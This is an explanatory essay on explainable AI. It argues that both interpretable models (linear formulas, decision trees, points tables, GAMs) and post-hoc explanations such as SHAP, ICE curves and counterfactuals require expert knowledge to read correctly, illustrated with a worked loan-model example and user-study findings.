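# Explanations of AI models that only experts can understand: why interpretable and black-box models share the problem, and what reduces it

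## What it means for an explanation to need an expert

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it deals with models that score individuals, for example by estimating the chance that a loan applicant will repay or that a patient has a disease. Researchers have built many methods for explaining such scores, but people without the right training often draw wrong conclusions from the explanations. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) attribute these errors to a gap between what an explanation means and what it seems to mean, which readers need expert knowledge to close.

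A predictive model is a rule for turning facts about a case, called features, into a number. A learning algorithm, not a programmer, works out the rule from past cases. Günther and colleagues use the example of a bank whose model has three features: age, yearly income and current account balance. The model is a function *f* that takes an applicant *x*, here a list of three numbers, and returns a score *f(x)*. The bank grants the loan if *f(x)* reaches a threshold *t*.

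A rule found in this way can score well for bad reasons. Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to a textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw that did not lower its results on test images. Cases like this are one reason people want to see how a model reaches its answers, which is much easier with some models than with others.

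A white-box model, also called an interpretable or glass-box model, is one whose whole calculation a person can inspect and follow. Examples include a short decision tree (a branching series of questions about the case), a linear formula and a points table. Outsiders cannot follow a black-box model's calculation, either because the owner keeps it secret or because it is too large. Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, writes that people can observe the inputs and outputs of such a model but cannot interpret the operations in between. The distinction depends partly on size, since even a linear formula can become too complex for people to understand when it has too many features, as Du, Liu and Hu (2018) point out in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*.

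Chromik, drawing on the social sciences, defines an explanation as both the answer to a why-question and the act of communicating that answer to someone. A white-box model can serve as its own explanation. A black box needs a separate method, applied after training, to produce a post-hoc explanation. One common type is the counterfactual explanation, which describes changes to the inputs that would have produced a different prediction. Another is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how far it moved one prediction away from a reference value; SHAP is the best-known method. *Methods Overview*, a later chapter of Molnar's textbook, also distinguishes interpretability by design from post-hoc interpretability. According to Du and colleagues, a white-box model provides an undistorted explanation but may be less accurate, while a post-hoc method leaves the black box's accuracy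 intact but only approximates what the model does.

Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, describing the model's overall behaviour. A decision tree can provide both, since the whole diagram is a global explanation and one applicant's path through it is a local one. The two are easy to confuse in practice, but a feature that decided one person's case may matter little across everyone else's.

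### Who reads explanations, and what they may not know

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) list the people involved with a medical decision tool. Its developers want to monitor and improve it. Physicians who act on its output have to reconcile it with their own clinical judgement, then justify the recommendation to a patient. The patient, whose treatment depends on the tool, needs some reason to have confidence in it. Outside bodies such as legal agencies may also want to examine it. Most other settings likewise involve developers, professionals who act on predictions, people affected by the predictions, and auditors. Suresh and colleagues observe that researchers often don't say which of these groups their explanations are for, and that the resulting methods tend to suit the people who build models.

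It helps to sort readers by what they know as well as by their job. A practitioner has training in machine learning, a domain expert has training in the subject the model deals with, and a lay reader has neither. Suresh and colleagues rightly object to ranking everyone on one scale from novice to expert, because a cardiologist may be a beginner at statistics, and a loan applicant knows things about her finances that no one at the bank does.

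A reader may lack knowledge of machine learning and statistics. Du and colleagues warn that the weights in a linear formula, which look like a ranking of the features, can mislead when the features come in different units. For example, recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes its weight a thousand times smaller without changing the model's predictions. Someone who has fitted such formulas checks the units before comparing the weights, but other readers probably won't.

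Some explanations also require knowledge of the subject, which is separate from knowing how to read them. A doctor who sees that a diabetes model relies heavily on an odd measurement can suspect a fault, while a lay reader can read the same chart correctly and not know that anything is odd. Experimenters often remove this obstacle on purpose. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) presented a standard dataset on home-equity credit as applications for a higher credit card limit, because participants would find that more familiar. Such studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the subject is unfamiliar to the reader.

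People most easily overlook the need to know how the explanation method works. Xuan and colleagues showed nine people without machine-learning training a feature attribution for an applicant called Alex, in which some features had negative numbers. Four of the nine thought the numbers showed which way Alex should change those features. One reasoned that the values must be too low and that Alex should raise them. A negative number means only that the feature's current value lowered Alex's score relative to the reference, so it doesn't show whether a higher value would help.

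Xuan and colleagues call an explanation of this kind leaky because it simplifies by hiding technical details that a reader needs to interpret it correctly. They borrow the idea from "leaky abstractions" in software engineering. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question the reader wants to answer. The attribution for Alex is good enough for finding out which features counted most, but it is leaky when someone uses it to plan what to do next.

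People who know a model's subject don't necessarily understand the method used to explain the model. In *XALIGN* (2026), specialists tried out a visual tool for studying explanations. Those with a background in explanation methods could connect the attributions with a set of rules extracted from the model, but a meteorology data expert with less of that background found the link less intuitive. With only one such person, this illustrates the point more than it proves it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites a similar result for tax lawyers, who found the output of technical explanation methods completely unlike the material they normally work with.

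### How researchers measure understanding

The most direct test of whether people understand a model is to give them a new case and ask what the model will predict. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls such tests proxy tasks and distinguishes understanding the model from understanding the explanation. To test whether people understand the explanation, researchers ask questions about it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues had 200 people judge statements about disease-risk models as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was that raising a certain person's glucose to 135 would change the prediction from low risk to high. Participants could check it on a chart showing how the prediction changed with two of the features. They were right 85 per cent of the time with charts like that, and 50 per cent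 of the time when they were shown the model itself as an equation or a tree.

An explanation cannot answer some questions, and recognising them is a separate skill. The questions that an explanation can validly answer are its scope, and a conclusion beyond that scope is an out-of-scope inference. *Explanation Navigator* includes an online experiment with 316 people in which six of the ten questions were out of scope, so the correct reply to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who received a feature attribution and no further help answered 67.6 per cent of the in-scope questions correctly and 28.7 per cent of the out-of-scope questions. A second group saw ICE (individual conditional expectation) curves, which plot how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. This group recognised only 16.4 per cent of the out-of-scope questions.

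Survey-takers may assume that every question has a proper answer, which would lower these figures. But this is unlikely to be the only reason they are low. In the nine interviews, people had to explain how they reached each conclusion, and all nine ranked the features by the slope or shape of the ICE curves, which cannot support a ranking.

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people how well they understood, usually on a scale of five or seven points. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, found many variants, including ratings of confidence, ease and perceived transparency. Such ratings remain common. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested a language model's explanations of XAI charts on 128 people and found that the explanations raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Neither rating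 measures whether participants read the charts correctly.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) gives the basic reason to doubt people's reports of their own understanding, which will be inaccurate if they hold misconceptions or don't know what they have missed. The clearest demonstration is in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), where 189 people were asked to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security benefits. One group practised with explanations that carried real information about the underlying calculator, another with text that looked like an explanation but added nothing, and a third with no explanations. All then took a test unaided. The people who had received real explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received the empty ones, yet the two groups were equally satisfied. The benefit over having no explanation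 was less certain. It was statistically significant for the bonus money that participants earned by accuracy, but fell just short of significance for the size of their errors. Satisfaction isn't quite the same as a feeling of having understood, but the result suggests that questionnaires can fail to show whether an explanation helped.

Other studies come closer to measuring whether people feel they understand. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who saw contrastive rules reported understanding a system's decisions better than people who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its behaviour, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people who drew unsupported conclusions from a feature-importance chart were more confident than those who recognised that the chart was not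 enough to answer the question.

People sometimes underrate their own understanding as well as overrate it, so researchers can't correct self-ratings just by adjusting them downward. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier work in which white-box explanations improved people's test results but lowered their ratings of their own understanding, probably because the explanations held so much information that readers noticed how much they hadn't taken in. A comparison of white-box and black-box models that relied on self-ratings could therefore favour the wrong kind of model.

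### False explanations and misread ones

According to *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), an explanation works only if the model predicts accurately, the explanation method gives a faithful account that meets the reader's needs, and the reader understands that account and uses it properly. A faithful account matches what the model computes. Some post-hoc methods search for an explanation with no guarantee of finding a good one, so the result may misdescribe the model. The reader cannot tell this from the explanation alone and may well accept it.

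An explanation can also fail when everything in it is true. In the loan example of Günther and colleagues, the bank turns down an applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. Its letter gives the counterfactual that she would receive the loan with a balance of $14,000. Suppose this is correct. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The counterfactual establishes that *f* reaches *t* at one point, (32, 50,000, 14,000), but she will reapply with the values (34, 55,000, 14,000). Her plan therefore rests on two assumptions that the letter does not state. These are monotonicity, which means that more income or savings cannot hurt her application, and stability, which means that the advice still holds after small changes in the remaining features. Both can fail if the bank uses a model such as a random forest, which combines many decision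 trees and can have a very irregular boundary between approval and refusal.

Günther and colleagues concede that a bank is unlikely to use a model that odd, but they argue that the applicant can't know whether it does. An expert couldn't tell from the letter alone either. The expert's advantage is knowing which conclusions to hold back until the bank supplies more information.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* shows that people can misread an explanation even when it is faithful to the model. All its explanations described small white-box models, so the experimenters could check them against the models directly. Most participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They did best at spotting the limits of counterfactual explanations, but only 39 per cent of their answers about those limits were right.

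Better explanation algorithms can address false explanations, but they do much less for a reader who has a true explanation and cannot use it. This second problem is why some explanations are useful only to experts. The questions to settle are why it happens so regularly, how far white-box models share it, and which remedies have reduced it in tests of readers' understanding.

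## What a reader must know to read a white-box model

A white-box model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent the model, though readers can still misread it. The knowledge they need depends on the model's form, and even the simplest forms require more than they seem to.

### Linear and logistic formulas

A linear formula multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. When the model predicts an amount, such as the price of a house, the total is the prediction. When it predicts whether something will happen, the total has to be converted to a probability between 0 and 1. A logistic formula does this by treating the total as log-odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero when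 the chance is 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below it.

Suppose a bank uses this invented model:

log-odds of approval = −2 + 0.05 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.9 × missed payments

An applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment has log-odds of −2 + 2 − 0.9 = −0.9. To convert log-odds L into a probability, the reader calculates 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where e is about 2.718. The result is a 29 per cent chance of approval. Without the missed payment her log-odds would be 0 and her chance 50 per cent.

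A missed payment lowers the chance by different amounts for different applicants. An applicant who earns $118,000 and has missed one payment has log-odds of 3, and removing the missed payment raises his chance from 95 to 98 per cent, which is 3 percentage points rather than 21.

| Income | Missed payments | Log-odds | Odds of approval | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.41 to 1 | 29% |
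| $40,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| $118,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 20.1 to 1 | 95% |
| $118,000 | 0 | 3.9 | 49.4 to 1 | 98% |

In both cases the log-odds rise by 0.9, which multiplies the odds by about 2.46. How much the probability changes depends on the applicant's starting probability. A missed payment therefore has no fixed effect in percentage points, and the formula includes no warning for a reader who expects one.

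Ranking the features is just as easy to get wrong, because coefficients depend on units, as Du and colleagues warned. With income in thousands of dollars, the coefficient for missed payments, 0.9, is eighteen times the coefficient for income, 0.05. With income in hundreds of thousands, its coefficient would be 5 and the order would reverse. The coefficients do support a comparison that keeps the units, which is that one missed payment cancels out $18,000 of income (0.9 / 0.05 = 18). To say which feature matters more overall, the reader also needs to know how much each one varies among applicants, and the formula doesn't include that. If incomes typically differ from the average by $30,000 and missed payments by half a payment, the typical effects on the log-odds are 1.5 and 0.45, and income matters more. Among people with troubled credit histories, missed payments might typically differ by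 two, for an effect of 1.8, which would make them matter more than income.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists what someone needs to know to reason about a linear model: the meaning of the coefficients, the need to put features on a common scale, and the effect of correlation between features. Correlation is probably the hardest to spot. If income and account balance rise and fall together, a model that predicts loan repayment can divide the weight between them in many ways with almost no change in accuracy. A tiny coefficient for income is therefore poor evidence that income has little to do with repayment. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an influential defence of interpretable models, acknowledges that correlated features can produce very different linear models that perform equally well.

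Formulas are even harder to read when they include interaction terms, which add something only when several features occur together. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic formula to people's guesses about how various algorithms rank social media posts. The formula had a term for each of three yes-or-no properties of the algorithm, for each pair of them, and for all three together. The coefficient for all three together was 1.826, and e^1.826 is about 6.2. Popowski and colleagues present this as the ratio between the odds of a correct guess when an algorithm has all three properties and the odds when it has none. But an algorithm with all three also has each single property and each pair, so the comparison needs all seven coefficients, which add up to 2.19 and make the ratio about 9. The error doesn't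 affect the paper's conclusions, but it shows that even people who fit such formulas for a living can misread them.

### Decision trees and rule lists

Following a decision tree to its prediction requires no arithmetic. The reader starts at the top, answers each question for the case at hand and follows the branches to a prediction. Most people can do this after a brief introduction, but they find it harder to tell which features mattered.

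The question at the top of a decision tree can have little effect on the tree's predictions. A tree might first separate applicants under 40 from the rest and then apply nearly the same income test to both groups, so that age makes almost no difference to anyone's result. Many people assume that the top question is the most important one, and Sokol and Flach cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training made this mistake.

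People may also wrongly assume that every condition on a path helped to decide the case. Imagine a bank that refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, owes tax or has recently missed a payment. If a tree checks these grounds in that order, an applicant refused at the last step has the path "never bankrupt, owes no tax, missed a payment", although the missed payment alone was enough. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved that, whatever the order, any accurate tree for *m* such grounds has a path with *m* conditions, only one of which is needed for the refusal.

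Izza and colleagues also found this problem in published trees that researchers had optimised to be as small as possible. Between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths in these trees contained at least one unnecessary condition, and one path used five features when only two were needed. In a tree that Izza and colleagues trained on lending data, 73 per cent of the 23 paths contained unnecessary conditions, and on those paths a quarter of the features were unnecessary on average. The figures for other datasets were much lower, and in a few cases zero. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that determined a diagnosis.

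*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) overstates its case when it calls the interpretability of decision trees a misconception. Izza and colleagues acknowledge that their argument equates interpretability with short explanations, and a path with unnecessary conditions still leads to the right prediction. A reader can follow that path to check how the model reached a result, but can't tell from it which facts were decisive. That takes a further calculation, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second but few people could do by eye on any but a small tree. To find out what would have changed the result, the reader has to compare the path with branches that end in a different prediction.

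Rule lists, which are closely related to trees, can be misread in a similar way. Rudin gives a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. Each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives this as a reason why rule lists need explaining too. A reader can safely take any one of Rudin's three rules alone because they all predict an arrest, but doing so would be a mistake in a list with mixed predictions.

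### Points tables

A points table assigns a few points to each fact about a person, and the reader adds them up and looks up the total. Doctors have used such tables for decades. Rudin shows one that a learning algorithm produced to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Two or more prior arrests add a point, for example, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. Scores from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9, 26.9, 50.0, 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3 per cent.

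These are exactly the probabilities given by log-odds equal to the score minus one, so the table is a logistic formula with whole-number coefficients. Someone has already converted the log-odds to probabilities, so the reader can see that going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points of risk and going from 3 to 4 adds only 7. If an official passes on the score without the row of percentages, people will naturally assume that each point adds the same risk or that a score of 4 is twice as bad as a score of 2.

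Round numbers also hide how coarse the categories are. A person with one prior arrest gets the same score for prior arrests as a person with none. Someone with a score of 0 who leaves prison at 39 has an estimated risk of 26.9 per cent, against 11.9 per cent for an otherwise identical person who leaves at 40. People's behaviour doesn't change that much when they turn 40, so the jump comes from grouping ages into bands. To discount it, a reader needs to know something about how people build such tables.

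### Generalised additive models

Straight lines are often too crude. A missed payment may matter less to someone who has already missed ten, and extra income may stop helping above a certain level. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a function of one feature, drawn as a chart. To work out a prediction, the reader finds the person's value on the horizontal axis of each chart, reads off the heights and adds them to the constant. In a yes-or-no model the total is usually in log-odds, so she must convert it as before. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features, each of which she must look up on a separate two-way chart.

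The height of a curve looks as if it should mean something on its own, but it doesn't. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that one can add any constant to one curve and subtract it from another without changing the predictions. The loan model, which is a GAM with straight lines for curves, can illustrate this. In the original version, an income of $40,000 contributes 0.05 × 40 = +2. An equivalent version measures income from an average of $50,000:

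log-odds of approval = 0.5 + 0.05 × (income in thousands − 50) − 0.9 × missed payments

Now the same income contributes −0.5, but both versions give the applicant a 29 per cent chance. Her income would appear to help her in a chart of the original version and to count against her in a chart of the other. Modellers usually remove this ambiguity by centring every curve on its average, but a reader has to know that they have done so and that a negative contribution is then one below the average.

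Centring doesn't help with correlated features. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data in which three of seven features (1, 5 and 6) directly determined the outcome, and feature 3 was closely related to feature 5. A GAM that used features 1, 5 and 6 had an average error of 0.528 on new cases, and one that used 1, 3 and 6 had an error of 0.539. The two models are almost equally accurate, but someone who saw only the second would conclude that feature 3 directly determines the outcome and never learn that feature 5 does. Zhang and colleagues urge caution in calling GAMs interpretable, and suggest showing domain experts several good models instead of one.

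The look of the curves can also mislead. According to *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), they range from smooth lines to staircases depending on the type of GAM and its settings. A sudden step at an income of $60,000 could reflect a real threshold in the data or just the way the algorithm builds its curves. Zhang and colleagues note that smooth curves can also hide real jumps. Unlike a practitioner, a lay reader has no reason to ask which algorithm produced the chart.

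### Large models and unfamiliar features

All these forms become unreadable when they grow too large. Sokol and Flach observe that a large decision tree is as transparent as a small one, since every question can be inspected, but many people can no longer reason about it. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and complains that older tree-building methods may use 200 conditions where five would do. Some large models can still be read in parts. A person can follow one path through a large tree, or study one curve of a GAM that has fifty, but she sees only part of the model.

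A short formula is also hard to understand if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) give the example of a linear model that has few terms but uses embeddings as its features. Embeddings are the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or image. A reader can multiply the third number by 1.2 but can't work out what it stands for. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines interpretability relative to a user with a particular vocabulary, and its first premise is that the model and the user share concepts.

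An experiment by Popowski and colleagues suggests that a simpler calculation isn't always easier for people to predict. The researchers showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without revealing how it worked. After some practice with feedback, participants guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm reliably followed a single concept that people readily notice, and 54 per cent of the time otherwise, barely better than chance. Participants could predict rankings based on a language model's ratings of writing quality, which come from an enormous calculation, but not rankings based on a plain count of first-person pronouns. The experiment didn't test whether people can read white-box models, because participants never saw a formula, and telling them that the algorithm counted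 pronouns might have made its rankings easy to predict.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin still rejects black boxes with explanations as a substitute for white-box models when a decision can take away someone's liberty or harm their health. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the black box, because if it were, the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which.

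An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still misstate the reasons for them. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, whose formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If the formula were public, people could check whether it uses race. A judge could also see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for that.

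Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models predict less well than black boxes on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit records. The three-rule list described above predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. A decision tree with seven end points and a GAM with eleven features both reached about 72 per cent accuracy, the same as a neural network and a large collection of trees. The paper's explanation is that noisy data usually allow many models of similar accuracy, and a large enough set of them is likely to include a simple one.

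The dispute isn't over. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still states that accuracy generally falls as explainability rises, and *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the question as contested. For tabular data, Rudin has the better evidence. She accepts that images and speech are harder cases, because the choice of algorithm makes a real difference to accuracy in them.

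In the FICO test, however, models of similar accuracy relied on different features. Scrambling an outside credit-risk estimate increased one model's error by 18 per cent and hardly affected another's. A person who correctly reads a white-box loan model therefore learns which features that model uses. An equally good model may use different ones, and neither is a safe guide to what causes people to default.

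Rudin writes that interpretability is specific to the domain, and she doesn't claim that there is one kind of model everybody can read. For credit records, an interpretable model may be a short list of rules, but brevity makes little sense for the pixels of a photograph. There she favours a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, much as a birdwatcher would. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject.

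### The reply that transparency is not enough

Sokol and Vogt ask who that "someone" is. A model can satisfy its engineers and the specialists who advise them, they argue, and remain unintelligible to everyone else. Transparency is necessary for understanding but insufficient, because it presupposes an observer with the skill to use it. They express this in a formula that develops an earlier one by Sokol and Flach:

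Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the formula is a definition in symbols, not a calculation. Transparency is the information that the model makes available. Context is the situation in which people use the model and the background knowledge they bring. Reasoning is how people use the context to turn that information into an understanding. In the loan example, the bank's statistician and the applicant see the same formula. The statistician knows how to convert −0.9 to 29 per cent and knows not to rank 0.05 against 0.9. The applicant may know neither, in which case the model is explainable to the statistician but not to the applicant.

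When a decision tree is too large to read, software can do some of the reasoning for the reader by finding two neighbouring end points with different predictions and reporting the condition that separates them. This explanation is post-hoc, but it is true to the model because it comes directly from the model's structure. Sokol and Vogt conclude that the line between interpretable models and explained ones is less sharp than Rudin suggests.

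Rudin had already allowed for part of this. She describes a loan model with hundreds of grounds for refusal, too many to read, but each refused client needs to see only one that applies to them. She also concedes that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that some high-stakes tasks might require a black box, though she has not encountered any. Sokol and Vogt agree that models built to satisfy the constraints of their domain are best for high-stakes decisions.

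That leaves little disagreement about which model a hospital or court should choose. Rudin's case for interpretable models holds wherever a competent person will inspect the model, because that person can find faults that a post-hoc explanation might conceal, including on behalf of people who can't read the model. Sokol and Vogt are right that a patient or defendant may still not understand it.

Rudin's own group has since run into the problem. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose a way for lenders to give true reasons for refusals without letting competitors reconstruct the model. If the real rule is to refuse anyone with an income below $5,000, the lender may give a young applicant the reason "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". They count this as faithful because everyone who fits the description is refused. They would also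 add a notice that other reasons may exist. A logician could work out from the notice that age might be irrelevant. Most applicants would probably expect their chances to improve at 21, but they would be refused again if their income was still below $5,000.

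## What a reader must know to read a post-hoc explanation

With a post-hoc explanation, people don't have to read the model itself, but they have to know how the method reduced the model to a few numbers or a picture. The invented loan formula is too simple for a bank to need a post-hoc method, but it is a useful example because the whole calculation is visible, so readers can easily check what each kind of explanation leaves out.

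### Feature attribution

SHAP takes its method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP the players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between one applicant's prediction and a reference value, usually the average prediction. Imagine starting from the average and letting the applicant's features arrive one at a time. Each arrival moves the prediction by some amount, which can depend on the features that came earlier, so the rule averages over every possible order. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

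φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of features, and the sum (Σ) runs over every group S that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty group. The vertical bars count the features in a set. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! counts as 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the software uses the applicant's own values for the features in S and fills in the rest from other applicants, so the second bracket is the change in that average when *i* joins S.

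The loan formula was:

log-odds of approval = −2 + 0.05 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.9 × missed payments

The applicant earns $40,000 and has missed one payment. Suppose that applicants earn $50,000 on average and have missed an average of 0.5 payments.

| Applicant's own values in use | Log-odds | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| None (average values for both) | −2 + 2.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 | 51.2% |
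| Income only | −2 + 2 − 0.45 = −0.45 | 38.9% |
| Missed payments only | −2 + 2.5 − 0.9 = −0.40 | 40.1% |
| Both | −2 + 2 − 0.9 = −0.90 | 28.9% |

Income lowers the log-odds by 0.5 whether it is added first (from 0.05 to −0.45) or second (from −0.40 to −0.90), so its Shapley value is −0.5. The Shapley value for missed payments is −0.45. Adding both values to the reference gives the applicant's actual log-odds, 0.05 − 0.5 − 0.45 = −0.9.

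This additive property is one of SHAP's main attractions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that only Shapley values combine this property with two other conditions. An absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before. For linear formulas with unrelated features, they also give a shortcut: multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The reference is easy to get wrong even here. They start the shortcut from the formula's constant, −2, instead of the average prediction, which gives a total of −2.95.

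A SHAP chart for this applicant would have two negative bars of similar length, one for income and one for missed payments. Each bar shows only the product of the feature's weight and how far her value is from the average. Her income is below average and has a positive weight, while her missed payments are above average and have a negative weight, so both products are negative. The chart therefore doesn't show that she needs a higher income but fewer missed payments to improve her chances.

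Positive and zero bars are no better as advice. Income would contribute +0.5 for someone who earns $60,000 and nothing for someone who earns $50,000, but the same raise would increase both people's log-odds by as much as it would increase hers.

To read her chart correctly, the applicant would need to know several things that such charts often omit:

- The numbers are in log-odds. In percentage points, measured from an applicant with average values, income lowers her chance by 11.8 and the missed payment by 10.6. On this scale the order of arrival matters, since income takes off 12.3 points if it comes first and 11.2 if it comes second.
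- The comparison is with the average applicant. Against a group that averages $30,000 and two missed payments, the reference would be −2.3, and her contributions would become +0.5 and +0.9.
- Software can fill in the absent features in different ways. Suppose the formula also included account balance with a weight of zero, and that balances rose and fell exactly with incomes. If the software fills in each feature independently, income gets −0.5 and balance gets nothing. If it uses only combinations that occur among real applicants, her balance gives away her income, and each gets −0.25.
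- The numbers may be estimates. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, so software often works from a sample, and a second run can give slightly different results.
- More income raises the log-odds, and more missed payments lower them.

All but the last of these are among the ten items that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, ask researchers to report with any attribution. They cite work finding that, with another popular method, Integrated Gradients, changing the reference from zero to the average could reverse the sign of most features' attributions. They don't consider this a fault, because changing the reference changes the question being answered, but a reader has to know which reference the researcher chose.

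A statistician who knew the averages and knew that the formula is linear could work out from the chart which way each input should change. Dividing −0.5 by (40 − 50) gives 0.05, so income should go up, and dividing −0.45 by (1 − 0.5) gives −0.9, so missed payments should come down.

This trick fails with a black box. A model's score might rise with the number of credit cards up to four and then slowly fall. Someone with six cards may still score higher than the average applicant, who has one, and so get a positive contribution for cards, although a seventh would lower her score. The attribution reflects the difference between her and the average applicant, but to decide whether to get another card, she needs to know how the score changes from six cards to seven.

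Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Among models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, many pairs share the same SHAP values for a person yet behave quite differently near that person's data. Someone who has only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance when guessing whether raising a feature will raise the output. Specialists make this kind of inference too. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall result.

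The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations may be more reliable for the networks people train in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise answering such questions directly, by changing the feature and running the model again.

### ICE curves

An ICE curve shows how the model's prediction for one person changes as one feature changes. For the loan applicant, the income curve would show a 29 per cent chance of approval at $40,000, 50 per cent at $58,000 and 95 per cent at $118,000. She could read the effect of a raise from the chart without knowing about log-odds or averages.

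Her income curve did not show how much her income had counted against her. A second applicant who has also missed one payment but earns $50,000 would get an identical curve, because the software varies income over the same range and keeps missed payments at one. Yet income contributed −0.5 to the first applicant's result and nothing to the second's. The curve's steepness also depends on the units and on how far the axis stretches, so comparing the slopes of two features is as unreliable as comparing two coefficients.

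The income curve also changes only the applicant's income. Her earnings triple along the curve, while the rest of her file stays that of a person earning $40,000. If few real people have files like that, the model had little data to learn from at the far end of the curve, so that part may be unreliable. The curve also describes only this applicant, because in a model with interactions the same raise may help one person and do nothing for another.

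### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed these explanations for automated decisions, describes the ideal one as changing the inputs as little as possible. If the bank approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance, the applicant on $40,000 could have qualified by earning $58,000 or by having no missed payment. To say which change is smaller, someone has to decide how many dollars are equivalent to a missed payment.

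A common solution is to divide each change by how much the feature typically varies. If incomes typically differ from the average by $30,000 and missed payments by 0.5, the raise measures 0.6 and the missed payment 2, so the letter would mention income, the smaller change. If missed payments typically differ by 2, the missed payment measures 0.5 and the letter would mention it instead, even though the applicant and the model are the same. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the spread of the data can't show how hard a change is for a real person.

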